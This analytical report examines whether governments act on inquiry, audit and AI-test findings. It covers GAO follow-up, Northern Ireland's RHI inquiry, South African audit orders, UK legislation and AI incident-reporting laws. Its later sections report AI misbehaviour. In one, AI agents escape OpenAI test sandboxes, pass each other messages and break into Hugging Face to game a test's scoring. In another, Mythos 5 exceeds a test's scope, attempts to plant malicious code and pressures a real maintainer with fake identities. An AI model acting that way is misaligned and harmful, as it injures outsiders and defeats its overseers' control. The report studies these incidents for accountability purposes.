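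Some of the rejections were probably right, although the researchers couldn't check the reasons organisations gave, and recipients have an interest in calling criticism impractical. Forcing organisations to carry out all 164 recommendations would have made some of them waste money on measures that didn't suit them. It would also have given organisations good reason to fight Victoria's coroners in court over the wording of recommendations, which could have made three-year investigations even longer.

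These are weak objections to a duty to reply, which leaves the decision with elected ministers and requires them to explain it. A more serious objection is that it may achieve very little. Replying takes up officials' time and can produce letters that only look like progress. A short deadline may also encourage vague answers, since a department that hasn't yet worked out the cost of a reform can't honestly promise it. Allowing a brief first reply within three months and requiring a costed plan later would partly address this.

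A duty to reply would have made some difference in a few of the earlier cases. It would have required ministers to address the proposals that the official response to the home insulation report left out. It would not have affected PwC's unfinished report on Robodebt, because there was no final report to answer. The proposed Public Office (Accountability) Bill and audit office checks go further than a duty to reply. The bill would change what officials must disclose, and the checks have someone other than the report's recipient examine the results.

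## Do independent follow-up and binding orders work better?

A department with a duty to reply still describes its own progress. Under stronger arrangements, an outside body checks what the department has done or orders it to act, or the law punishes officials who hide evidence from investigators. Public bodies under regular outside checking have carried out more recommendations than governments did in the main studies of inquiries, though the kind of recommendations they receive probably explains part of the difference. In South Africa, orders and the threat of them have helped recover public money. But a sponsor with something to hide can weaken most of these tools by withholding records or not keeping them.

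### The American audit office

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, it spent 96 percent of its investigative resources on work that Congress had requested or required. The agencies it examines belong to the executive branch, so GAO seldom blames the people who ordered the work.

GAO can't make an agency carry out a recommendation, so it keeps following up. Its staff update the status of each open recommendation at least once a year, and they can't mark one as implemented on the agency's word alone. They have to document the action, for example from agency papers, databases or interviews, and a senior executive then reviews the decision. Partial action doesn't count. Anyone can look up the open recommendations in a public database, and GAO writes to the heads of most departments each year about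 the ones it considers most important.

According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for 2025, agencies had fully implemented 77 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier. In the study of six Australian inquiries, governments had fully implemented 37 percent of the recommendations after at least five years.

The 77 percent looks like a recovery from the year before, but GAO had changed the way it counts.

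| Fiscal year of the count | When GAO made the recommendations | Years allowed | Fully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2016 | 4 | 77% |
| 2021 | 2017 | 4 | 76% |
| 2022 | 2018 | 4 | 77% |
| 2023 | 2019 | 4 | 75% |
| 2024 | 2020 | 4 | 70% |
| 2025 | 2020 | 5 | 77% |

The last two rows describe the same recommendations, measured a year apart. Agencies completed another 7 percent of them in the fifth year, more than the usual 4 percent. Because of the change of method, the 2025 figure does not reflect how agencies are treating more recent recommendations. Even with the extra year, GAO missed its target of 80 percent.

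Some agencies act much later than that. In 2016 GAO recommended minimum call-centre hours for the companies that manage federal student loans, and the Department of Education introduced them in October 2024. A 2014 recommendation to include tax breaks in an official list of federal programmes took until January 2025 to be carried out. A temporary inquiry would have closed years earlier, leaving nobody to follow up on its recommendations.

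Nobody can say how much GAO's follow-up raises the implementation rate, or whether it doubles it, because no comparable group of federal agencies receives GAO's recommendations without follow-up. Other factors may also explain the higher rate. GAO tries to make its recommendations specific, feasible and cost-effective, and to address them to someone with the authority to act, while many inquiry recommendations need a new law or the cooperation of several governments. Agencies also know that the same auditors will be back next year, and that Congress, which sets their budgets, reads the reports.

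Agencies can be much slower to act on the recommendations GAO calls priorities, which are the ones it thinks need the attention of an agency's head. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Cites NASA Inaction on 2025 Priority Recommendations* (2026) reports that NASA made no progress in a year on its three. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, implemented one of the 14 on its list from May 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026). GAO then removed the priority label from eight others and added a new recommendation, which left six on the list.

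These cases are consistent with the 77 percent figure because they cover about a year instead of five, and GAO chooses its priorities from recommendations that agencies haven't yet implemented.

### When the White House won't cooperate

GAO can check only what it has information about. In May 2025 it found that the Trump administration had broken the law by withholding money that Congress had approved. The following week Mark Paoletta, the chief lawyer at the White House budget office, rejected the finding and wrote that the White House would cooperate only when doing so didn't impede the president's agenda, according to Government Executive (2025). He also complained that GAO was asking too many questions.

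Others have withheld information since. GAO asked the White House and 25 federal agencies about people who had worked for DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting group. The White House said it had trained DOGE employees in ethics and record-keeping but wouldn't supply the documents to prove it, according to NOTUS's *Congress' Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* reports that GAO has sometimes failed to get records of a kind it used to get easily.

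GAO does have a legal route to these records, which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described in an article about a dispute with the federal personnel office. GAO first sends the agency's head a written demand, and the agency has 20 days to justify withholding the records. GAO can then report the refusal to the president, the White House budget office and Congress, and finally sue. This procedure works best against an agency that is defying the president. When the White House is refusing, the president and the budget office are on the other side of the dispute, so only Congress or a court can help.

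The president also helps choose the head of GAO. The last permanent head left in December 2025, at the end of a single 15-year term, and a senior GAO official took over temporarily. A commission of members of Congress must suggest at least three successors. The president can ask for more names before nominating one, and the Senate must confirm the choice. Lawfare expected the acting head to serve for a few months to a few years. The long term protects auditors well once they are appointed, but the vacancy gives an administration that is fighting GAO a chance to influence who comes next.

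So far the conflict doesn't seem to have stopped agencies from acting on old recommendations. They completed the extra 7 percent in the fiscal year that included Paoletta's letter. The drop in new recommendations may be a bigger problem. GAO made 1,833 in fiscal year 2025 and 1,173 in 2026 (GAO 2026), a fall of 36 percent, although it issued almost as many reports and other products. Missing records could have contributed to the fall, but so could the subjects Congress chose, and one year is weak evidence of a trend. If lack of access is the reason, the implementation rate won't reflect it, because that rate includes only recommendations that the auditors were able to write.

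### Following up on public inquiries

Most British public inquiries get no systematic follow-up. In *A better inquiries system is needed to deliver lasting change*, O'Brien (2025) cites an estimate that parliamentary committees had checked the implementation of only six of 68 inquiries held between 1990 and 2017. O'Brien, a former head of the health department, led its work on the response to the inquiry into poor care at Mid Staffordshire hospitals. The department made many of the changes, but she knows of no final account of what happened to each recommendation. In her experience, political will is strongest for a year or two after a report and then often fades.

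O'Brien later sat on the panel of a Northern Irish inquiry that tried to solve this problem. The inquiry examined the Renewable Heat Incentive, a subsidy for renewable heating that had no workable limit on its cost. Recipients could make money by burning fuel they didn't need. The panel reported in March 2020 with 314 findings and 44 recommendations, according to the Northern Ireland Audit Office's *Northern Ireland Non-Domestic RHI Scheme*. One recommendation was for the audit office to check progress on the others.

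| Time since the inquiry's report | Recommendations implemented | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 18 of 44 | 41% |
| 4½ years | 26 of 42 | 62% |

The first count comes from Dunton (2022), *Progress with NICS cash-for-ash reforms dubbed ‘disappointing’*, and the second from the Northern Ireland Audit Office's report of October 2024. The auditors thought departments were likely to implement another 11 but didn't expect them to complete the remaining five. This is a good result for an inquiry that criticised the government's own officials, though it is only one inquiry.

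The auditors had a legal right to go into departments and examine records, so they could do more than read progress reports. O'Brien says one of their biggest difficulties was reportedly getting past departments "marking their own homework" to the evidence. The Irish News' *Watchdog hits out at Stormont department over access to RHI governance review* reports that the Department of Finance, which was leading the reforms, didn't give them timely access to adequate records to support its claims of progress. The department also wouldn't commit to the audit of record-keeping that the inquiry had called for.

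If a department keeps poor records, its auditors may be unable to tell whether it has made a change, so it can frustrate them without openly defying them. But the auditors can refuse to count the change as made, and they can tell the public why. Nobody can do this with the British government's voluntary dashboards.

The success of Australia's equine influenza inquiry, apparently the strongest case for outside checking, seems to be at least partly due to what it recommended. The inquiry had an independent monitor and a 100 percent implementation rate, but its recommendations were modest, and the outbreak had given everyone involved a good reason to want better controls. The Northern Irish recommendations, by contrast, concerned how a whole civil service worked, and after four and a half years a determined auditor with legal powers still hadn't got all of them carried out.

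A government could test fairly cheaply whether independent follow-up works better. After the next long inquiry report, auditors could track a random half of the recommendations while departments report their own progress on the rest. A separate team could then assess all of the recommendations five years later.

### Orders and debts in South Africa

American and Northern Irish agencies can keep resisting their auditors if they are willing to bear the embarrassment. South Africa's Auditor-General, however, can eventually issue an order under a 2018 amendment to the Public Audit Act. Mondaq's *AGSA annual report reveals ZAR3.47 billion financial losses recovered* describes the legal basis for this power, which covers "material irregularities". These are breaches of the law, fraud, theft and similar misconduct that cause or are likely to cause a large financial loss, the misuse or loss of an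 important public resource, or substantial damage to a public institution or the public.

Masia (2026), a presentation on the Auditor-General's work, sets out what can happen if the official in charge of an organisation doesn't deal with an irregularity properly:

1. The auditors recommend action in their audit report, or refer the case to another public body for investigation.
2. If the official doesn't carry out the recommendations, the Auditor-General orders remedial action, which is binding.
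3. If the official disobeys the order and the state has lost money, the Auditor-General can issue a certificate of debt, a demand that the official repay it.

The official knows from the start that ignoring a recommendation could become expensive for them personally. That makes this power much stronger than a duty to reply, which the recipient can meet by sending a letter.

In November 2024 a parliamentary committee welcomed the recovery and prevention of R3.47 billion in losses through this process. Of that total, the state had recovered only R1.55 billion, was still trying to recover R1.14 billion and had prevented the loss of R0.78 billion (Parliament of South Africa, 2024). SAnews' *Government urged to strengthen accountability* gives a later, lower figure of R2.41 billion prevented or recovered. The two totals may cover different organisations, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily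 mean that results got worse.

Public bodies still have large losses to deal with. TimesLIVE's *Unimpressed AG warns of minimal progress in audit outcomes* (2026) reports 161 material irregularities with an estimated loss of R9.1 billion, through failures such as paying for goods that never arrived and not collecting revenue. Only 36 percent of audited organisations had clean results. The Auditor-General, Tsakani Maluleke, said she had found no clear improvement in financial management, accountability or service delivery, and that organisations hadn't adequately heeded her office's advice.

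The process seems to fix individual cases without changing how public bodies generally behave. But the evidence for both claims is weak, because some organisations would have recovered their money without any threat from the auditors, and general standards might have fallen further without the new powers. Counting the orders and certificates wouldn't resolve this, since officials who take a threat seriously will act before the Auditor-General has to carry it out.

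An official who wants to resist can use the steps to delay, because each one offers another chance to promise action. Cases that the auditors refer to other bodies also depend on how quickly those bodies work. In September 2025 a committee of the Parliament of South Africa (2025) heard from the police unit and the special investigators who handle these cases. The committee welcomed their progress but worried about how long some investigations were taking. The extra pollution inspections in Gujarat suggest that finding violations may achieve little unless a costly penalty follows.

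The bigger limitation for reports that blame a government is that the South African process is aimed at the officials who run public bodies and requires a breach of the law or similar misconduct. It mostly doesn't cover a minister who ignores good advice and makes a lawful but dangerous decision. Such powers would not have helped with the British housing department's delay in revising its fire guidance, unless the delay itself was unlawful.

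Independent follow-up and binding orders might have helped with Robodebt, but an auditor would first have had to discover that the scheme was unlawful. Officials misled the Ombudsman's office when it looked into whether the scheme was lawful.

### Punishing officials who mislead investigators

Britain's Public Office (Accountability) Bill deals with that earlier stage. It would require public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries and other investigations. According to UK Parliament (2026), it would also make it an offence for them to mislead the public, replace the common-law offence of misconduct in public office with new offences, and help people take part in inquiries where the conduct of a public authority is in question.

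The government introduced the bill in the previous session of Parliament and carried it over in April 2026 (Ministry of Justice, *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2026). The Commons then passed it and sent it to the Lords on 16 July 2026. At that point it still had to go through all its main stages there before becoming law.

The candour duty governs only the evidence that officials give to an investigation, so a department could hand over every document and then do nothing about a damning report without breaching the duty. The bill might still make inaction harder, because a minister can't easily dismiss findings based on the department's own full disclosure.

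A similar law in Australia would have given the officials who dealt with the Ombudsman in 2017 a strong reason to hand over the 2014 legal advice at once. It would have helped less to explain what happened to PwC's report, because nobody had recorded the reason. A duty of candour therefore works better alongside a duty to record important decisions, though the Northern Irish auditors' experience suggests that departments may resist that duty too.

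The bill also treats politicians differently from officials. In February 2026 Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb, a Green member of the Lords, asked why the offence of misleading the public excluded MPs and peers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026). British ministers nearly always sit in one of the two Houses. How much the exclusion protects them when they speak as ministers could matter a great deal, because they are the sponsors with the most to lose from an honest account.

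### Objections to stronger powers

The risk that unelected investigators would make policy is a good reason not to let an inquiry chair order a government to build, ban or fund something. That risk is much smaller with the powers described here. GAO and the Northern Ireland Audit Office can't overrule anyone, and an agency that disagrees with a recommendation can keep refusing in public. The South African orders do override officials, but they concern illegality and misconduct, and being elected doesn't entitle a government to break the law or lose public money through fraud.

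Defensive compliance is harder to prevent. If auditors want documents, officials may concentrate on producing them. A department can satisfy a recommendation for staff training by running a course that staff soon forget. GAO partly deals with this by estimating the benefits of its work separately from the implementation rate. It claimed $62.7 billion in financial benefits for fiscal year 2025, and it requires its staff to show that its work helped cause each one. However, dollar estimates work much better for cancelled loans and prevented fraud than for disasters that didn't happen.

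The most serious objection may be that investigators will start asking for less. GAO uses the implementation rate to judge its own performance. Auditors who fall short of the 80 percent target can press agencies harder or write recommendations that agencies were likely to accept anyway. Either would raise the rate, so outsiders couldn't tell from the rate alone which had happened. There is no direct evidence that GAO's staff write easier recommendations, but they have an incentive to.

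Inquiries face a similar temptation to drop recommendations that departments would resist. After tracking the six Australian cases, Stark and colleagues advised inquiries to protect their recommendations against hostile conditions in the public sector. That is sensible if it means naming the organisation responsible for carrying out each recommendation and checking that it has enough staff. But it would be harmful if a panel dropped its proposal for an outside regulator because the department would hate it, since that proposal may follow most directly from what the department did wrong.

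People are less tempted to make recommendations easy to carry out when someone else does the follow-up. In Northern Ireland, the panel disbanded after writing its recommendations, and the auditors had to check a list they hadn't written, so neither group had much reason to make the list easy.

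## What has happened to government tests and audits of AI systems?

Agencies that test AI systems usually control whether the results are published. In three recent cases, the results were awkward for a government body. An American standards agency didn't publish its report. British police chiefs tightened the settings on a biased face-recognition system, but police forces then got the change overturned. Britain's AI Security Institute, whose own test went wrong, published an account within a week and changed its procedures within about two months.

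### The American red-teaming exercise

In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, trying to make AI products misbehave, an exercise called red-teaming. NIST, the US standards agency, ran the exercise with the AI safety company Humane Intelligence. The products included Meta's language model Llama and a system for generating video avatars, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which summarises an August 2025 WIRED story.

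The teams found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards, which reflected badly mostly on the companies. They also tested a NIST framework that lists the risks of generative AI and found some of its categories too vague to use. That reflected badly on NIST, though finding such gaps is one purpose of a trial.

NIST didn't publish the report, as a participant confirmed in *unofficial publication* (2025), a short post on a Williams College website. They noted that this was in January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office, and invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

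According to WIRED, officials withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration, but this explanation rests on unnamed sources. NIST and its parent department declined to comment, and the coverage names no official who made the decision. The sources had different theories about what the new government would have disliked. One anonymous participant suspected opposition to work on diversity, while another theory was that the government now cared more about AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction.

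A former NIST employee told WIRED that it had been "very difficult" to release similar studies even under President Biden. If so, the report might have stalled no matter who won the election. The political explanation is still plausible, even if nobody gave an order. Officials who expect a new government to dislike a report may hold it back to protect their agency, and outsiders can't easily tell this from an ordinary delay.

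The new administration doesn't seem to have objected to red-teaming itself, since its AI action plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of testing. The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. NIST was therefore due to revise its guidance while a report on the practical weaknesses of that guidance remained unpublished. It isn't known whether NIST staff used the report internally.

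The original report still doesn't seem to have been published. NIST has published other work from the same programme, including a pilot evaluation that combined model testing, red-teaming and field testing. NIST (2025) presents the pilot mainly as a demonstration of how to combine different kinds of evidence. It is unclear whether the pilot included any of the Arlington results.

The companies may still have been able to fix their products while the report was private, because some of their representatives attended the exercise. Keeping it private probably harmed other developers most, who could have checked their own systems for the same weaknesses, along with anyone trying to apply the framework.

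### Face recognition and the match threshold

British police can compare a picture of a suspect, for example from a security camera, with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The database holds more than 19 million of these photographs, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Police run an estimated 25,000 such searches a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*.

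The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, provides the face-recognition system. In winter 2023, under the previous government, it commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute, to test the software for accuracy and bias. The police's chief scientific adviser and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, were also involved. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* states that the test was meant to help police understand and reduce bias, and to inform future investment. The ministry was also trying to increase face-recognition searches significantly, so a bad result would threaten the programme.

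The laboratory searched for people who weren't in the database and measured how often the software wrongly returned a match. Quinn reports in Digit that this happened in 5.5 percent of these searches for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people.

These figures apply only to certain settings. A trained operator handles each search, so a false match doesn't lead automatically to an arrest, but it does show an investigator a photograph of an innocent person as a possible suspect.

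The settings matter because the software scores each photograph on how closely it resembles the suspect and returns only those above a threshold. A higher threshold removes false matches but also some correct ones. Police leaders learned of the bias in September 2024, and the chiefs' council ordered forces to use a higher threshold, according to the online magazine DESIblitz.

Police forces then got the order overturned. Documents seen by Liberty Investigates and the Guardian show that the forces complained that their searches were producing fewer potential suspects.

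The number of potential suspects is a poor measure of what the forces lost, because it would fall even if the higher threshold removed only innocent people. Their concern was reasonable, since a missed match can leave a serious crime unsolved. But to justify the reversal, they would have needed to show how many of the lost matches were correct and how many had helped to solve a crime.

The Home Office published the test on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police leaders learned of the bias. At the current rate, police would have run roughly 350,000 searches in that time. The Home Office released the report alongside a consultation on police use of face recognition, according to the APCC, the association of the commissioners who oversee police forces. Several APCC members called the bias "concerning".

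Publication of the results brought in the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a permanent investigator that enforces data protection law and could have been involved much earlier. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Nobody has shown that officials deliberately kept the results from the ICO, but it was in much the same position as the ombudsman who began investigating Robodebt without the 2014 legal advice.

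Responsibility for the problem was also divided. The Home Office minister Sarah Jones told Parliament that the government had already acted on the findings (Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025)). She said the Home Office had commissioned the test as the provider of the system, so that forces, as its users, could satisfy themselves that they were meeting their legal duty on equality. Her colleague Lord Hanson said the ministry "supports policing in managing that risk" (Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2025)). Although this may be an accurate account of the law, in practice it let the ministry leave the threshold to the police, who could in turn blame the software the ministry had given them.

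Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reported that officials were looking for a new algorithm, while civil liberties groups wanted a pause in the wider use of face recognition. A better algorithm would be preferable to a higher threshold because it could reduce the bias without losing as many correct matches. However, it would take longer to introduce, and police could have kept the higher threshold while they waited.

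### The AI Security Institute's inquiry into its own test

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body inside Britain's technology department, tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. It set seven models a security challenge and ran it 122 times.

In ten of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. The Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the Institute has found no resulting harm.

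The Institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI's *Incident Report* came out a week later. It contained several admissions about the Institute's own safeguards:

- Staff had deliberately given the models open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. They had accepted this risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".
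- The security team caught the behaviour through general monitoring. Nothing was built to watch the test as it ran.
- In some runs a faulty prompt led the model to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules.
- Nobody had specifically told the models to avoid deceiving people or using the internet in this way.

The faulty prompts don't explain every case, because a model also broke out of the intended scope in some runs where it had the correct instructions.

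The government's public account was more flattering. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told The Indian Express that the Institute "caught it and stopped it quickly" and that this was what it was set up to do. Staff did end all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. The exercise was designed to measure hacking skill, so the Institute discovered the problem by accident. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, the government's cyber security agency, said of several recent incidents that relying on detection after the fact would not be enough.

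The Institute couldn't easily have hidden the incident. Mythos 5 had acted on GitHub, a public website for sharing code, and another user had already identified the code there as malicious, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. The Institute also had to warn the people affected. AI companies had disclosed similar incidents in the preceding weeks, which probably made the admission less embarrassing. Even so, the Institute could have left out much of what it published, such as the faulty prompts, which outsiders would have had trouble discovering.

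AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs tests. On 1 October, its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI had made all three changes, with help from the NCSC, and could resume most testing. AISI described this as the first phase of the work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms one of the changes, that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests. AISI has also searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

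### How much was the model's fault?

On 23 October AISI (2026) published a second investigation, into why the model had behaved as it did. This change of subject could have shifted the blame from the Institute to Anthropic, but one of the experiments also helps show how much the Institute's own omissions mattered.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, returned to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary that the model was using to keep track of its work, adding statements that suggested the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet so that it couldn't harm anyone.

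| What the researchers added to the summary | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| About 4 clarifications | Continued the attack, but when asked directly, usually answered that it would harm a real person and was out of scope |
| 16 clarifications | Continued the attack in every trial |
| 16 clarifications and an instruction not to attack | Continued the attack in 3 of 25 trials |

An explicit instruction stopped the attack in 22 of 25 trials, whereas facts about the maintainer had never stopped it. The Institute had given no such instruction in July because it wasn't clear then that models trained to behave safely needed one. A sentence forbidding attacks on outsiders would probably have prevented much of the behaviour, but it would not have been a sufficient safeguard, which supports the Institute's decision to restrict the internet connection.

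This inference has limits because the researchers put the instruction in a summary of earlier work. A tester would normally put it in the original task, where it might have more effect on a model. The trials were also simulations of a single incident.

The researchers built 100 other simulated scenarios and ran eight recent models through them to see whether the problem was wider. Six of the eight sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. This makes it less likely that the July incident came from one unusual model or one badly written prompt. The result also helps the Institute, since a fault found in many models looks less like a tester's mistake. But one might expect a tester who works with such models every day to have found the fault earlier.

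Anthropic's newer models attacked less often, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these models were better behaved or just better at recognising a test. They suspect that models attack because training rewards them for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. This explanation is tentative because the researchers lacked information about how Anthropic trains its models.

### Who checked the Institute's account?

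All six researchers work for the Institute, so a government body was investigating its own test. They shared findings with Anthropic, and a few people at each organisation could read the full records of what the model did. Anthropic published a separate analysis on the same day.

Anthropic would benefit if people blamed the design of the test, and the Institute would benefit if they blamed the model, which makes their agreement useful. Both accept that Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and that the Institute had deliberately connected it to the internet. But Anthropic was analysing its own model's alignment, so it had little reason to investigate who at the Institute had decided to keep the connection open, or whether anyone had objected.

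The Institute asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and investigates incidents, to carry out an outside review. In August the two were still working out the review's scope. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that the Institute was sharing the records with METR, so the review was not finished when the Institute published its own conclusions.

METR can use records of the test to check whether the Institute described the model's behaviour accurately. To learn why managers accepted the risk, it would also need to interview staff and see documents from before July. If its review covers only the test records, METR could confirm the Institute's account of the model without checking the Institute's account of its own conduct.

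### Do early or cheap findings fare better?

These cases offer only weak evidence that governments act more readily on problems that cost little to fix, and no evidence that they act more readily on problems they find early, before coming to depend on a system.

| Test | Time from discovery to publication | What acting on it involved | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST red-teaming | Not published | Clarifying a framework and warning developers | None confirmed |
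| Police face recognition | More than a year | Accepting fewer matches, or replacing the software | Forces overturned the higher threshold; officials sought a new algorithm |
| AI Security Institute | One week | Pausing tests and adding controls | Three changes in about two months |

The face-recognition case fits both ideas. Police already depended on the system, and when the quick remedy gave them fewer leads, they dropped the remedy. The Institute's case has more to do with what people had to give up than with timing, because open internet access was an established practice that the Institute could change without replacing anything. The pause disrupted its work, but nobody outside had to give up anything valuable.

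The NIST case is evidence against both. Its teams were trying out a framework, and rewriting some vague definitions would have cost very little. If WIRED's sources are right, the report was a problem because publishing it was politically risky, not because of what the repairs would cost.

Control over the remedy may explain more. The Institute ran the test, was responsible for the problem and could make the changes itself. The Home Office had to persuade police forces, which bore the immediate burden. Publicity may also have mattered, because the Institute's mistake had already affected people outside government, while only those who had seen the results could see the bias in the police software.

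Three cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and, like the famous disaster reports, they became known only because something made them public. If a department tests a model, finds that it is biased and quietly drops it, early testing has clearly succeeded, but there may be no public record. There may also be no record if the department uses the biased model anyway. A fair comparison would need a register in which agencies listed each test before they knew the result, then recorded what they found and whether they used the model.

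## What must follow an AI incident or a critical outside audit?

When one of an AI company's own tests goes wrong, the company faces much the same conflict of interest as the AI Security Institute, because it holds the records, decides how closely to investigate and pays for any repairs. The European Union and California now require some companies to report serious incidents to a public authority, and New York will do so from January 2027. None of these laws requires a company to publish a reply to an outside investigator's findings. In the best-documented incident so far, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and California officials concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in to the state.

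### What the reporting laws require

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | Developers of the largest models | Developers of the largest models |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| By when | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
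| Who examines the incident | The European Commission may evaluate the model | The office must review the report | The office must review the report |
| What the public sees | No duty to publish the report | A yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | A yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |
| Must anyone act or reply? | The Commission can demand safety measures | The company must follow its own published safety plan | The company must follow its own published safety plan |

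The European duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act. It applies only once a company has put a model on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. The Commission has the strongest powers of the three authorities, because Article 93 lets it ask a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model, and it can fine a company that refuses. The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but The National Law Review reported in July that an amendment had postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028.

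The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. They must report any "critical safety incident". Under the law's narrow definition, someone must usually have died or been injured, or a catastrophe must have caused harm. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

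The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses the same definition but sets a shorter deadline. The governor signed it in March, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Officials in either state can read a report and do nothing more. In California they may share it with the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, but the report is exempt from public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed report could teach others how to repeat an attack. But it also means that a company's customers, and the organisations its models might damage, may never learn what officials were told.

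The duty to follow a published safety plan comes closest to a duty to act. Large developers in California and New York must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and then do what they have described. However, each company writes its own plan and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California's law protects employees who report serious dangers, but according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, New York's final version left out whistleblower protections.

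The penalties for breaking these laws are also fairly small for a large company. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The laws apply in full only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

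In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, gave each AI agent a piece of software to break into through a particular weakness. To prove it had broken in, the agent had to retrieve a hidden code called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' skill accurately, and ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers.

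Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They left messages for one another in Artifactory, an internal service for downloading software, and used it to reach the internet. On 11 July they broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, hoping to find out how the test was scored. Many already had the correct flags, but they believed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version didn't check this.

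OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and The Next Web's summary of its technical report.

| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how serious this was |
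| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | On-call staff decided the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity put Artifactory out of service | Security staff rebuilt it, and the tests resumed |
| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

Hugging Face detected and ended the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced its part five days later.

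The first warning came more than six weeks before the attack. As in the Robodebt case, people inside the organisation had relevant information that didn't reach those deciding whether to continue. There is no sign that anyone at OpenAI hid it, and an agent leaving notes in a software cache may not have looked dangerous in May. But after the June alert and the July outage, someone should have asked what else the agents were doing.

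### Why no law clearly required a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

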